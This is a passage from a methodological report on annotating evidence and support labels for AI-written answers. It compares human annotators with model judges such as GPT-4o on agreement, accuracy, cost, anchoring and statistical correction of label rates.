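Trained annotators can therefore judge support fairly consistently when asked a yes-or-no question about a whole answer. Agreement on support was lowest for news summaries, which also took the longest to judge. For clarity in Wizard of Wikipedia, alpha was only 0.60 even though annotators gave the same rating 93% of the time, because nearly all the answers were clear and alpha falls when most labels are the same.

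Two of the paper's authors also rated 50 items from each of two tasks, first separately and then together until they reached a consensus. The annotators agreed less with this expert consensus than with one another. Alpha for support fell from 0.76 to 0.54 on the QReCC conversations and from 0.69 to 0.61 on the summaries. Alpha for whether a summary was clear fell to −0.04, slightly below chance agreement.

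Most of these disagreements involved real ambiguity, and the experts were usually stricter. In one conversation, the answer said that John Mayer had created a charity, but the matching sentence in the source gave the name only as "mayer". The annotators accepted this as support, but the experts did not. The two groups applied the same guidelines with different thresholds, and measuring agreement among the annotators alone would not have revealed this.

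### Agreement on finer choices

People agree less when they have to choose particular sentences or words, or give a more detailed rating. The table compares a broader and a finer judgement from each study. The studies use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are useful, and sometimes the measure changes even within a row.

| Study | Broader judgement | Finer judgement |
|---|---|---|
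| Xu and colleagues (CiteEval) | Where a statement came from: alpha 0.980 | Rating of its citations from 1 to 5: alpha 0.774 |
| Hadifar and colleagues | Whether a paragraph gives support: 90.4% the same | Which sentences give it: 42.9% identical |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, TyDi QA | Answer that the document supports: 68.9% the same | Evidence sentences: F1 55.3% |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, BoolQ | Answer that the document supports: 65.8% the same | Evidence sentences: F1 49.8% |
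| Chakravarti and colleagues | Overlap of answer spans: F1 76.3% | Identical answer spans: 61% |

For CiteEval, three professional annotators worked on each answer independently, after three pilot rounds to remove ambiguities from the guidelines. Xu and colleagues report almost perfect agreement on whether a statement came from the retrieved documents, the user's question, an earlier part of the answer or the model's own knowledge. Alpha, the agreement measure, corrects for lopsided labels, so the high figure is not due to most statements coming from the retrieved documents. Annotators had more room to differ when rating the citations, because they had to weigh missing evidence, redundancy and credibility.

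Agreement fell much more when annotators had to choose sentences. In *EduQG*, Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues (2022) asked two master's students in linguistics to find the textbook passages that answered multiple-choice questions. On a sample of 125 questions, the students usually agreed on whether a paragraph helped to answer the question, with a kappa of 0.8. They then had to select only the necessary sentences. Their selections were identical for 42.9% of paragraphs, overlapped for another 33.4%, and had no sentence in common for the remaining 23.7%. Hadifar and colleagues suspect that different sets of sentences could often answer the same question, but they did not test this.

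In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021) had full-time annotators mark evidence for yes-or-no questions in Wikipedia articles. One question was whether there was a year 0. According to the passage, the usual calendar has no year zero but astronomers' numbering does, so an annotator could correctly mark evidence for "no", for "yes" or for both.

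Different annotators marked sentences supporting opposite answers for 34 of the 127 TyDi QA questions that all the annotators answered. Some of these conflicts were probably mistakes, but the example of the year 0 is not. The exact spans also varied more than the F1 scores in the table show, because two annotators counted as agreeing if they marked any part of the same sentence and gave the same answer.

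Chakravarti and colleagues' higher figures come from an easier task. Annotators were given an answer that the asker had already accepted on a support forum, and had to find the matching text in a linked document. The project excluded answers split across several spans or longer than ten sentences. The guidelines called for the shortest span that would satisfy an expert, and explained how to treat introductions and examples. The F1 of 76.3% measures agreement between two of the researchers on 100 questions, not between the annotators who built the dataset. Even so, the two researchers chose different boundaries or different text for 39 of the questions.

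Boundaries cause part of the disagreement in related tasks too. In *MisSpans* (2026), annotators marked false statements in news stories. They agreed much more often when any overlap counted than when the spans had to be identical. But in *ClaimPT* (2026), where annotators marked claims in Portuguese news articles, the F1 was only 0.50 even though the scoring ignored differences of up to four characters at either end. It was low because annotators often disagreed about which passages were claims. When two annotators had identified the same claim, they agreed well on who had made it and when, with F1 scores above 0.75.

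### Checking whether annotations are correct

Reviewers can measure correctness by judging each annotation on its merits instead of comparing it with another person's. Kasner and colleagues did this with 216 model annotations, half marking errors in texts written from data and half marking propaganda techniques in news articles. The reviewers, who did not know which model had made each annotation, judged 49.5% fully correct. They then used the same method on 108 annotations by the crowdworkers who had passed the qualification test, and judged 45.3% correct.

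The human annotations came only from the texts written from data, so the fairest comparison leaves out propaganda.

| Verdict on 108 annotations | Crowdworkers | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 52 |
| Partly correct | 4 | 14 |
| Real error, wrong category | 17 | 13 |
| Incorrect | 31 | 26 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 | 3 |

A difference of three correct annotations is too small to establish that the models were better. The models also varied widely, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking getting 12 of 18 annotations right and GPT-4o getting five. The researchers sampled equal numbers from each error category for every model, so rare and difficult categories counted for more than they would in normal use. Seven of the paper's authors divided the review among themselves, and each annotation had only one reviewer, so nobody measured how consistent their verdicts were. The review also could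 not measure how many errors each annotator had missed in the texts.

On the same texts, the best models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with one another. For propaganda, the models fell well short of trained experts, who had a gamma of 0.31 with one another, compared with about 0.20 for the best model. The study's third task was marking translation errors, and none of its tasks involved finding evidence for a claim. Its results show how much the quality of crowdworkers' spans can vary, but they do not give an error rate for evidence annotation.

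A second study is more closely related to finding evidence. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to compare short hotel advertisements with longer descriptions and mark anything in the advertisements that the descriptions did not support. Only 24% passed two checks designed to be obvious. In one, the advertisement for a hotel in Dubai promised views across the Hudson River. Experts then reviewed 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32.

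The researchers suspect that when workers could not quickly find a fact in a long description, they marked it as unsupported. The experts saw this problem more often with long descriptions than with short ones. Yet the two sets of human spans agreed slightly better on long descriptions, with an F1 of 0.34 versus 0.28 on short ones when any type of error counted. Annotators can agree more and still be wrong more often, for example if they all give up on the same difficult facts.

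A model can agree with human annotators as much as they agree with each other and still annotate poorly. GPT-4o marked far too many errors, often for nonsensical reasons, but on the short descriptions its F1 with one set of human spans was 0.289, about the same as the 0.284 between the two human sets.

### Human judges and GPT-4o at TREC

In the largest direct comparison, Thakur and colleagues compared human and GPT-4o labels of whether cited passages supported the sentences in AI-written answers. The labels covered 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from 22 topics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the TREC evaluations, trained the human judges, who did not see GPT-4o's labels.

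| Label | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 3,110 |
| Partial support | 1,652 | 2,421 |
| No support | 2,338 | 1,211 |

The human judges and GPT-4o assigned the same label to 56% of the pairs. Given how often each label occurred, about 34% would have matched by chance, so kappa is about 0.33. The human judges assigned "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o did. In 15.1% of all pairs, the human judge assigned "no support" and GPT-4o assigned "partial support".

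To find out who was right, Thakur and colleagues asked an independent judge to label 537 pairs from scratch. The pairs came from these 22 topics and from 14 others for which the original judges had seen GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. On the 22 topics that the original judges had labeled from scratch, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time (kappa 0.29) and with the original judge 31% of the time (kappa −0.03). The paper's introduction gives kappas of 0.27 and 0.07, which come from the other 14 topics.

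The researchers drew 15 pairs per topic from those to which the original judge and GPT-4o had given different labels, so all 537 pairs were disagreements. The near-zero kappa therefore describes only these contested cases and does not mean that the original judges were guessing.

A rough calculation puts the result in proportion. Where the original judge and GPT-4o agreed, a third judge must match both or neither, so those pairs cannot favour either side. The other 44% favoured GPT-4o by 51% to 31%. Over all pairs, the independent judge would therefore have agreed with GPT-4o more often by about

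0.44 × (0.51 − 0.31) = 0.09

or 9 percentage points. This is approximate because the sample took the same number of pairs from each topic, however many disagreements the topic had.

If the independent judge was always right, the original judges were wrong on at least 30% of all pairs and GPT-4o on at least 22%. But the independent judge was only one person, and each judge favoured a different label. Across the 537 pairs, the independent judge chose "full support" half the time, the original judges chose "no support" 47% of the time, and GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time. A second model, Llama 3.1, also preferred "partial support", and in the topics judged from scratch it had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o but −0.20 with the original judges. The two models may share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that both were right.

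Thakur and colleagues also looked for the causes of individual errors. Human judges sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One judge chose "no support" for an answer's statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated and that the romance was age-appropriate, although the passage contained it in almost the same words. In other cases, judges accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, perhaps because they already knew the fact. One judge rated a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported, although the passage as shown in the paper did not mention Styles.

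GPT-4o made different mistakes. It confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, which led it to choose "full support" too readily. It also rated sentences as partially supported when they shared only a theme with the passage, which helps explain why it chose "no support" so rarely.

### Individual labels and average scores

Judges who often disagree about single sentences can still agree about which systems are better. Thakur and colleagues calculated each system's average support score from the human labels and again from GPT-4o's. They compared the two resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.79, so if there were no ties, the rankings agreed on about nine in ten pairs. GPT-4o gave higher scores than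 the human judges, but it did so for most systems, which hardly affects their order.

The next year's evaluation used longer questions and a different model. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared NIST's judges with GPT-OSS-120B. The rankings of systems again matched closely, while scores for individual questions varied more. This supports using a model to compare systems, but because the comparison uses average scores, it cannot show which judge was right about a particular sentence. In a separate task, the best automatic entries matched human grades of document relevance on a five-level scale only 30% to 34% of the time.

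Averaging has the same effect when all the annotators are human. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three people marked errors in generated texts. Their token-by-token agreement was low (alpha 0.37), but their agreement on the ranking of the systems was high. The researchers attribute the low alpha to unclear span boundaries and to the subjective category "misleading".

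Noisy human labels can therefore be good enough to choose between two systems. They are less suitable as gold spans, because a test of evidence marking compares each prediction with one annotation. Averaging over many items does not remove a bias that annotators share. If they consistently leave out the sentence that introduces a name, a model that includes it will lose points every time.

### Mistakes or several right answers

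Agreement may be low because annotators make mistakes, which would make their labels unreliable, or because the task has several right answers. In the second case, the annotators may still be reliable, and agreement is a poor measure of their reliability.

Mistakes are part of the explanation. Under any reasonable reading of the guidelines, the passage about Swift and Jonas is relevant to the sentence that cites it, and the Hudson River is not in Dubai. Kasner and colleagues' reviewers judged 31 of the 108 human annotations incorrect, even though the workers had passed a difficult test.

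In that study, when the reviewers judged a model's annotation correct, only 24% of its text overlapped with a human annotation of the same category, or 51% with a human annotation of any category. The low overlap is mainly a sign that the human annotations were incomplete. The task was to mark every error, so a real error that an annotator left unmarked was an omission rather than an alternative answer.

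Evidence for a claim is different, because an annotator usually has to mark only enough text to support the claim. Two people can therefore mark entirely different text and both be right, as with sentences 1 and 5 of the footbridge example. This could account for many of the paragraphs in *EduQG* for which the two students chose entirely different sentences. The eight models that James and colleagues used also chose different valid passages, which tiredness or carelessness cannot explain.

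Support labels fall between these cases. A passage cannot give both full support and no support to the same sentence, so when two judges choose those labels, at least one is probably wrong. The choice between neighbouring levels is less clear, and Thakur and colleagues found that most disagreements involved partial support. In one example, the answer says that Swift became less naive and more discerning in her choice of partners as she matured. The passage quotes someone saying she is now "way less naive". The original judge's label was "no support" and GPT-4o's label was "partial support". GPT-4o's label fits the written definition better, but a strict reader could object that the passage doesn't mention her choices.

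Carelessness and different thresholds probably matter most for support labels, while valid alternatives probably matter more for evidence spans, especially when a source repeats the same information. No study described here counts the two kinds of disagreement separately, so their shares are unknown.

Finding out whether a disagreement between two annotators is a mistake would require a third person to judge each span separately, without knowing who marked it. If both spans are sufficient, the disagreement is harmless and the gold annotation should record both. If only one is, the other annotator made a mistake. Ordinary adjudication loses this information, because the adjudicator keeps one answer whether or not the other was acceptable. Rashkin and colleagues let their expert raters mark a case as "either option acceptable", which preserves the distinction with almost no extra effort.

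## What annotation costs and how people and models share the work

Having two people mark every item and a third resolve their disagreements soon becomes expensive. Kasner and colleagues estimated the cost of span annotation in early 2025 for crowdworkers and models marking errors in the same kind of short text.

| Annotator | Cost per 1,000 texts | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $500 | 129.1 |
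| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $10.50 | 9.0 |
| o3-mini | $3.60 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), on the researchers' own computers | not given | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B), on the researchers' own computers | not given | 227.5 |

A crowdworker therefore cost 50 cents per text, about 140 times as much as o3-mini, although the models' marks were correct about as often.

The figure for human annotation seems to cover little besides wages. Workers earned an average of £10.70 an hour, so 129 seconds of work cost about £0.38, or close to 50 cents at the time. The researchers also paid all 230 people who took the qualification test. If these people worked at the pace of the main task, the five test texts cost about £395. Marking all 1,200 texts in the main dataset once would have cost about £460. Recruitment adds less to the cost of each item in a large project than in a small one.

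These prices apply to crowdworkers, and experts would cost more. Marking evidence may also take longer than marking errors in texts of about 118 words, because the annotator has to read the source. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a collection of 3,224 AI-written answers with their sources. The median source has 2,800 characters and would take about two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The longest has 94,000 and would take over an hour, so a few long documents can use up much of a budget.

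### Judging only the first citation

A limited budget also affects what people judge. In the TREC 2024 evaluation, systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, most of them 500 to 1,000 characters long. Thakur and colleagues could not afford to have people judge them all, so they had to choose between judging several citations per sentence on a few topics and one citation per sentence on more topics.

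The judges read only the first passage that each sentence cited, so that they could cover more topics. They produced 10,907 human labels on 36 topics, or about 300 per topic. If every sentence had cited three passages and the judges had read them all, the same number of labels would have covered only 12 topics. Systems often do well on one topic and badly on another, so covering more topics makes the comparison between systems more reliable.

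TREC scores a sentence 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. *Weighted precision* is the sum of these scores divided by the number of sentences with a citation, and *weighted recall* is the same sum divided by the number of all sentences. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without a citation, precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

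Because only the first citation is judged, a system could add 19 irrelevant passages after a good one without lowering its precision score, which is meant to penalise unnecessary citations. Sentences that need several passages also lose points unfairly. If a system cited sentence 2 and then sentence 3 for the claim about the Marden footbridge's designer, the judge would see only sentence 2 and could not rate the claim as fully supported. The comparison between people and GPT-4o is still fair, because GPT-4o judged the same first citations.

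### A budget for 10,000 items

The table shows what annotating 10,000 items would cost at the prices for crowdworkers and o3-mini, if each item takes as long as one of Kasner and colleagues' texts.

| Plan | Cost | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| One person marks every item | $5,000 | 359 |
| Two people mark every item | $10,000 | 717 |
| o3-mini marks every item | $36 | 0 |
| o3-mini marks every item and two people also mark 500 | $536 | 36 |
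| o3-mini marks every item and one person corrects them all, saving no time | $5,036 | 359 |

If the two people in the second plan disagree on a fifth of the items, getting a third opinion to settle them adds $1,000 and 72 hours.

The human check accounts for 93% of the cost of the $536 plan, so a cheaper model would save very little, and switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would add only $69. The size of the human sample affects the cost much more, since each additional item costs a dollar to mark twice.

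The $10,000 plan buys two human opinions on every item, while the $536 plan buys human opinions on only 5% of the items and an estimate of how often the model is wrong on the rest.

### Correcting a model's rate

Suppose the 10,000 items are claims with cited passages, and a developer wants to know what share of the claims the passages support. The model labels 80% of the claims as supported, while people label 72% of a random sample of 500 that way. The model seems to label too many claims as supported, so reporting 80% would ignore that error, but the 72% figure leaves out the 9,500 claims that people did not check.

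Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources:

corrected rate = model's rate on unchecked items − (model's rate on checked items − human rate on checked items)

If the model labels 80% of the checked items and 80% of the rest of the collection as supported, the corrected rate is 80 − (80 − 72) = 72%. If it instead labels 82% of the checked items as supported, the sample probably contains a higher proportion of supported claims than the rest of the collection, and the corrected rate is 80 − (82 − 72) = 70%.

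The precision of the result depends mainly on how often the model and the human annotators disagree. The standard error is

SE = √(σ²_d / n + σ²_m / N)

where *n* is the number of checked items and *N* the number of unchecked ones. With "supported" counted as 1 and "not supported" as 0, σ²_d is the variance of the model's label minus the human label, and σ²_m is the variance of the model's labels.

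Suppose they disagree on 20% of items. To produce the difference of 8 points, the model must be the only one to choose "supported" on 14% of items, and the people the only ones on 6%. Then σ²_d is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.194, σ²_m is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, and

SE = √(0.194/500 + 0.16/9,500) = 0.020

or 2.0 percentage points. The table compares this with other ways of estimating the rate.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error in points | 95% interval |
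|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 80% | 0.4 | 79.2% to 80.8% |
| 500 human labels only | 72% | 2.0 | 68.1% to 75.9% |
| Corrected rate, 20% disagreement | 72% | 2.0 | 68.1% to 75.9% |
| Corrected rate, 9% disagreement | 72% | 1.4 | 69.3% to 74.7% |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong rate if the human labels are right. With 20% disagreement, adding the model's labels to the 500 human ones does not make the estimate more precise. With 9% disagreement, the corrected rate is as precise as one from about 1,100 human labels alone, so people don't have to mark about 600 more items twice.

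The model is equally lenient in both cases. A constant bias is easy to subtract, but errors in both directions make the size of the correction uncertain.

If the model is inaccurate enough, the original method can give a wider interval than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels. In the case with 20% disagreement, a weight of about one half reduces the standard error from 2.0 to 1.8 points.

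The correction treats the human labels as correct. If the annotators are too strict, the corrected rate will be too low, however many items the model labels. The checked items must also be a random sample of the collection, because checking only the easiest or most disputed claims would give a misleading result.

The method corrects a rate but leaves individual labels unchanged. With 20% disagreement, about 1,900 of the unchecked labels would probably differ from a person's, and the calculation doesn't identify which ones. The method is therefore acceptable for reporting how often a system's citations support its claims, but it doesn't help in building an answer key, where every span should be right.

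### Showing people the model's answer

In *post-editing*, a person corrects a label or span that a model proposed. This could in principle improve every item, and Kasner and colleagues consider it promising for span annotation. It is worthwhile only if correcting is faster or more accurate than annotating from scratch, and if people still notice the model's mistakes.

At TREC, judges on 14 of the 36 topics saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. They chose the same label 72% of the time, compared with 56% for judges on the other 22 topics, who did not see it first. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also higher, at about 0.57 compared with 0.33.

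Judges who saw GPT-4o's label may have looked again for support they had overlooked. They may also have been subject to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The 14 topics may also have been easier. GPT-4o chose "partial support", the label involved in most disagreements, for 32% of pairs on those topics and 36% on the other 22. That difference looks too small to explain the whole increase, but nobody labelled the same pairs under both conditions, so the causes cannot be separated.

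The judges chose "no support" for 31% of pairs and GPT-4o chose it for 19%, so the judges were not simply copying the model. But they were not reliably right when they overruled it. An independent judge relabelled a sample of the remaining disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o in 52% of cases and with the original judge in 37%.

The sample contained only disagreements, so it could not be used to measure how often a judge had accepted a wrong label from GPT-4o, which is the mistake anchoring would cause. To find those mistakes, someone would have to relabel pairs on which the judge and GPT-4o agreed, without seeing either label.

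*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that measured anchoring more directly, although on a different task. In it, 410 crowdworkers identified themes in excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked without help, while others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

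Suggestions did not save time, although the researchers had predicted they would. People without help took an average of 54 seconds on the New York excerpts, compared with 78 for those who saw GPT-4's labels as text and 66 for those who saw them highlighted. The assisted groups spent some of the extra time answering an additional question about the quality of the suggestions.

People adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. They also reported more confidence in their work. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose significantly, even though the models' own labels had not changed.

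Identifying themes is more subjective than identifying evidence, so anchoring may be weaker when a passage plainly contains or lacks a fact. But annotators of evidence also make judgment calls, such as whether support is partial and how much context to include, and anchoring may be just as strong in those cases.

Annotators who check a model's suggested evidence spans may also miss other spans that are equally good. Suppose sentences 1 and 5 each show that the Marden footbridge opened in 1931, but a model proposes only sentence 1. An annotator can see that sentence 1 is sufficient and has little reason to look for sentence 5. The gold annotation would then omit sentence 5, even though the annotator made no mistake.

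Anchoring would also bias the statistical correction. If the people who check the 500 items can see the model's labels, they will probably disagree with them less often, and the model's rate will seem more accurate than it is.

One solution is to show annotators the model's output only after they have made their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts by attributes of the speaker, did this. The model then helped to find evidence the annotators had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian, which supported the label "vegetarian".

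In the original human labels, more than 90% of the marks were correct for eight of the nine attributes, but people often found only about half of the cases. The estimate of half comes from examples chosen because of disagreements, so it probably exaggerates how much people miss in general. Revealing the model's answer only after a person has done the whole task saves no labour.

### The case for human labels

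The main reason to keep people involved is that a test should be independent of the systems it scores. In TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues scored methods of detecting unsupported answers twice, once against human labels and once against a language model's labels. The model's labels matched the human ones for 74.9% of answers.

The paper does not name that model, but it was almost certainly the Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge that the researchers also tested. That judge had exactly the same accuracy, and the paper does not score it against the model's labels, although the table shows F1 for four other methods.

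| Detection method | Scored on human labels | Scored on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge with three examples of past mistakes | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge with an automatically improved prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| Consistency check using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Mistral (7B), fine-tuned on human labels | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The four methods scored within 3 points of one another on human labels. On model labels, the two judge variants gained about 24 points, while the Mistral model gained less than 5. Most of the judges' apparent advantage came from their similarity to the model that produced the labels. A more accurate labeller would leave less room for this bias, and current models are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a developer can only measure a labeller's accuracy by comparing its labels with an independent source.

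A model from a different company may not be independent enough. Llama 3.1, which Thakur and colleagues used as a second model judge, mostly agreed with GPT-4o on the disputed pairs, both on the post-edited topics (kappa 0.46) and on those that people had judged from scratch. Averaging the votes of several models cannot remove an error that most of them make.

People share errors too. After training, the TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If their errors had been independent, agreement should have meant at least 92% accuracy:

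0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92

This calculation assumes only one possible wrong label. If there were several, two people who erred independently would choose the same wrong one less often, so the expected accuracy would be higher. But some passages evidently misled more than one person, so annotators' errors are not independent of one another. The advantage of human annotators is that their errors are less likely to match those of the model being tested.

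Even that advantage depends on people doing the work themselves. Kasner and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may increasingly use language models to complete their tasks. A project could then unknowingly pay human rates for labels that a model produced.

People can also take responsibility for a label. A researcher can ask an annotator why a passage seemed insufficient, correct a misunderstanding and retrain that person, as Rashkin and colleagues did. In medicine or law, a named expert can answer for the result.

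A model can also give reasons for its marks, but they are unreliable. In Kasner and colleagues' study, reviewers judged 50.5% of the models' explanations fully correct. GPT-4o occasionally marked a passage as an error while explaining that it was accurate. The study can't fully compare models with people on this point, because the crowdworkers did not have to explain their marks.

### The case for model labels

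Models make it cheap to redo annotations. Suppose a team discovers, after labelling 10,000 items, that its guidelines should have required annotators to include the name each unclear pronoun refers to. Running o3-mini again costs another $36, while having two people redo everything costs another $10,000. A team using a model can therefore test several versions of the instructions before choosing one.

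Detailed guidelines help models as well as people. When Kasner and colleagues removed them from the prompt, F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Adding five worked examples raised Llama's score but lowered DeepSeek's. A person still has to write the guidelines and annotate a sample by hand to find out which prompt works.

Model annotations are not always repeatable. Kasner and colleagues could fix the settings of the open models to get stable results, but the commercial services generally did not allow this. A company can also withdraw a model, which prevents later researchers from recreating its labels. Publishing the labels, as Chen and colleagues did, preserves the dataset, but researchers would still need the model to extend it in the same way.

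Scale is a stronger argument. *DocAttriBench* has 295,554 examples. At the crowdworker's price and pace, marking every example once would cost about $148,000 and take 10,600 hours. VisualMRC, an earlier dataset of 30,000 questions about web pages, needed more than 500 human annotators. Few research groups could afford a human-made training set ten times that size.

Errors in model labels seem to do less harm in training than in testing. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral once on human labels and once on model labels, a quarter of which were wrong. Its F1 against human labels was 0.663 with the human training labels and only slightly lower, 0.643, with the model ones.

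The researchers also made three noisy versions of the human labels, each with 15% of labels wrong. In two versions, the errors came from annotators who had disagreed with the majority, and in the third they were random. Training on these versions gave F1 scores between 0.631 and 0.638, slightly below the result for the model labels. Judges that used only a few labelled examples in the prompt were less affected, changing by at most 1.4 points.

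Noise in the test labels can raise or lower a system's measured score. Random errors lowered the measured F1 of the five methods by 4 to 9 points. Replacing the final labels with all the dissenting labels of selected annotators hardly changed F1, and introducing the model's errors into the labels raised it.

### How recent projects divide the work

Recent projects range from fully human labels to model labels with a small human check.

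| Project | Who made the labels | How people checked them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two to six people per item | Researchers audited the annotators' training | 3,224 answers |
| Thakur and colleagues | One judge per pair, who saw GPT-4o's label on 14 of 36 topics | An independent judge relabelled 537 disagreements | 10,907 pairs |
| *Explicit Evidence Grounding* | GPT-5.4-mini, for two of three datasets | Researchers reviewed the evidence for every question | 2,099 questions |
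| Yuan and colleagues | Claude, following written instructions | Two people relabelled 60 questions | 420 questions |
| James and colleagues | Majority vote of eight models | Researchers checked 100 pairs of claims and evidence | 10,641 claims |
| *DocAttriBench* | A Qwen2.5-VL model | Three people marked 100 examples per source | 295,554 examples |

Only people annotated TRIVIA+, but the researchers still limited the work. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. This directed more effort to difficult sentences but could not catch errors that the first two people agreed on. For the second round, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability, removed the least reliable and had three people label each sample.

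In the projects where models made the labels, the quality of the human check matters more than the number of people involved. Yuan and colleagues set the required level of agreement in advance. Their two reviewers did not see Claude's labels and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.93). The sample included questions for which Claude had found no repeated evidence, so they could correct the rate for evidence Claude missed as well as for false alarms, much as in the example of the 500 claims.

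James and colleagues report that the eight-model panel was right in over 91% of the 100 pairs they checked. With a sample of that size, the true accuracy could be from about 84% to 95%. A dataset of more than 10,000 claims could therefore contain from a few hundred errors to well over a thousand.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding* compared GPT-5.4-mini's spans with BioASQ's existing spans, which the model had not influenced. For the other two datasets, the researchers post-edited the model's spans, which may have anchored their judgments. They also discarded examples without explicit evidence, roughly a quarter of one of these datasets and more than a third of the other, so the remaining questions are probably easier to annotate than the original sets.

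That study tested Qwen and Gemma, neither of which had helped create the answer key. A GPT model might have had an advantage on the same data.

*DocAttriBench* shows a milder form of the same problem. A Qwen2.5-VL model chose the gold regions by testing whether hiding a region made the answer less likely. When the researchers repeated the test on a sample, hiding the gold region made the answer less likely in 98.8% of cases with a Qwen2.5 model and 88.9% with an InternVL model. The regions were useful to both models, but the Qwen2.5 result was higher partly because a model from the same family had chosen the regions.
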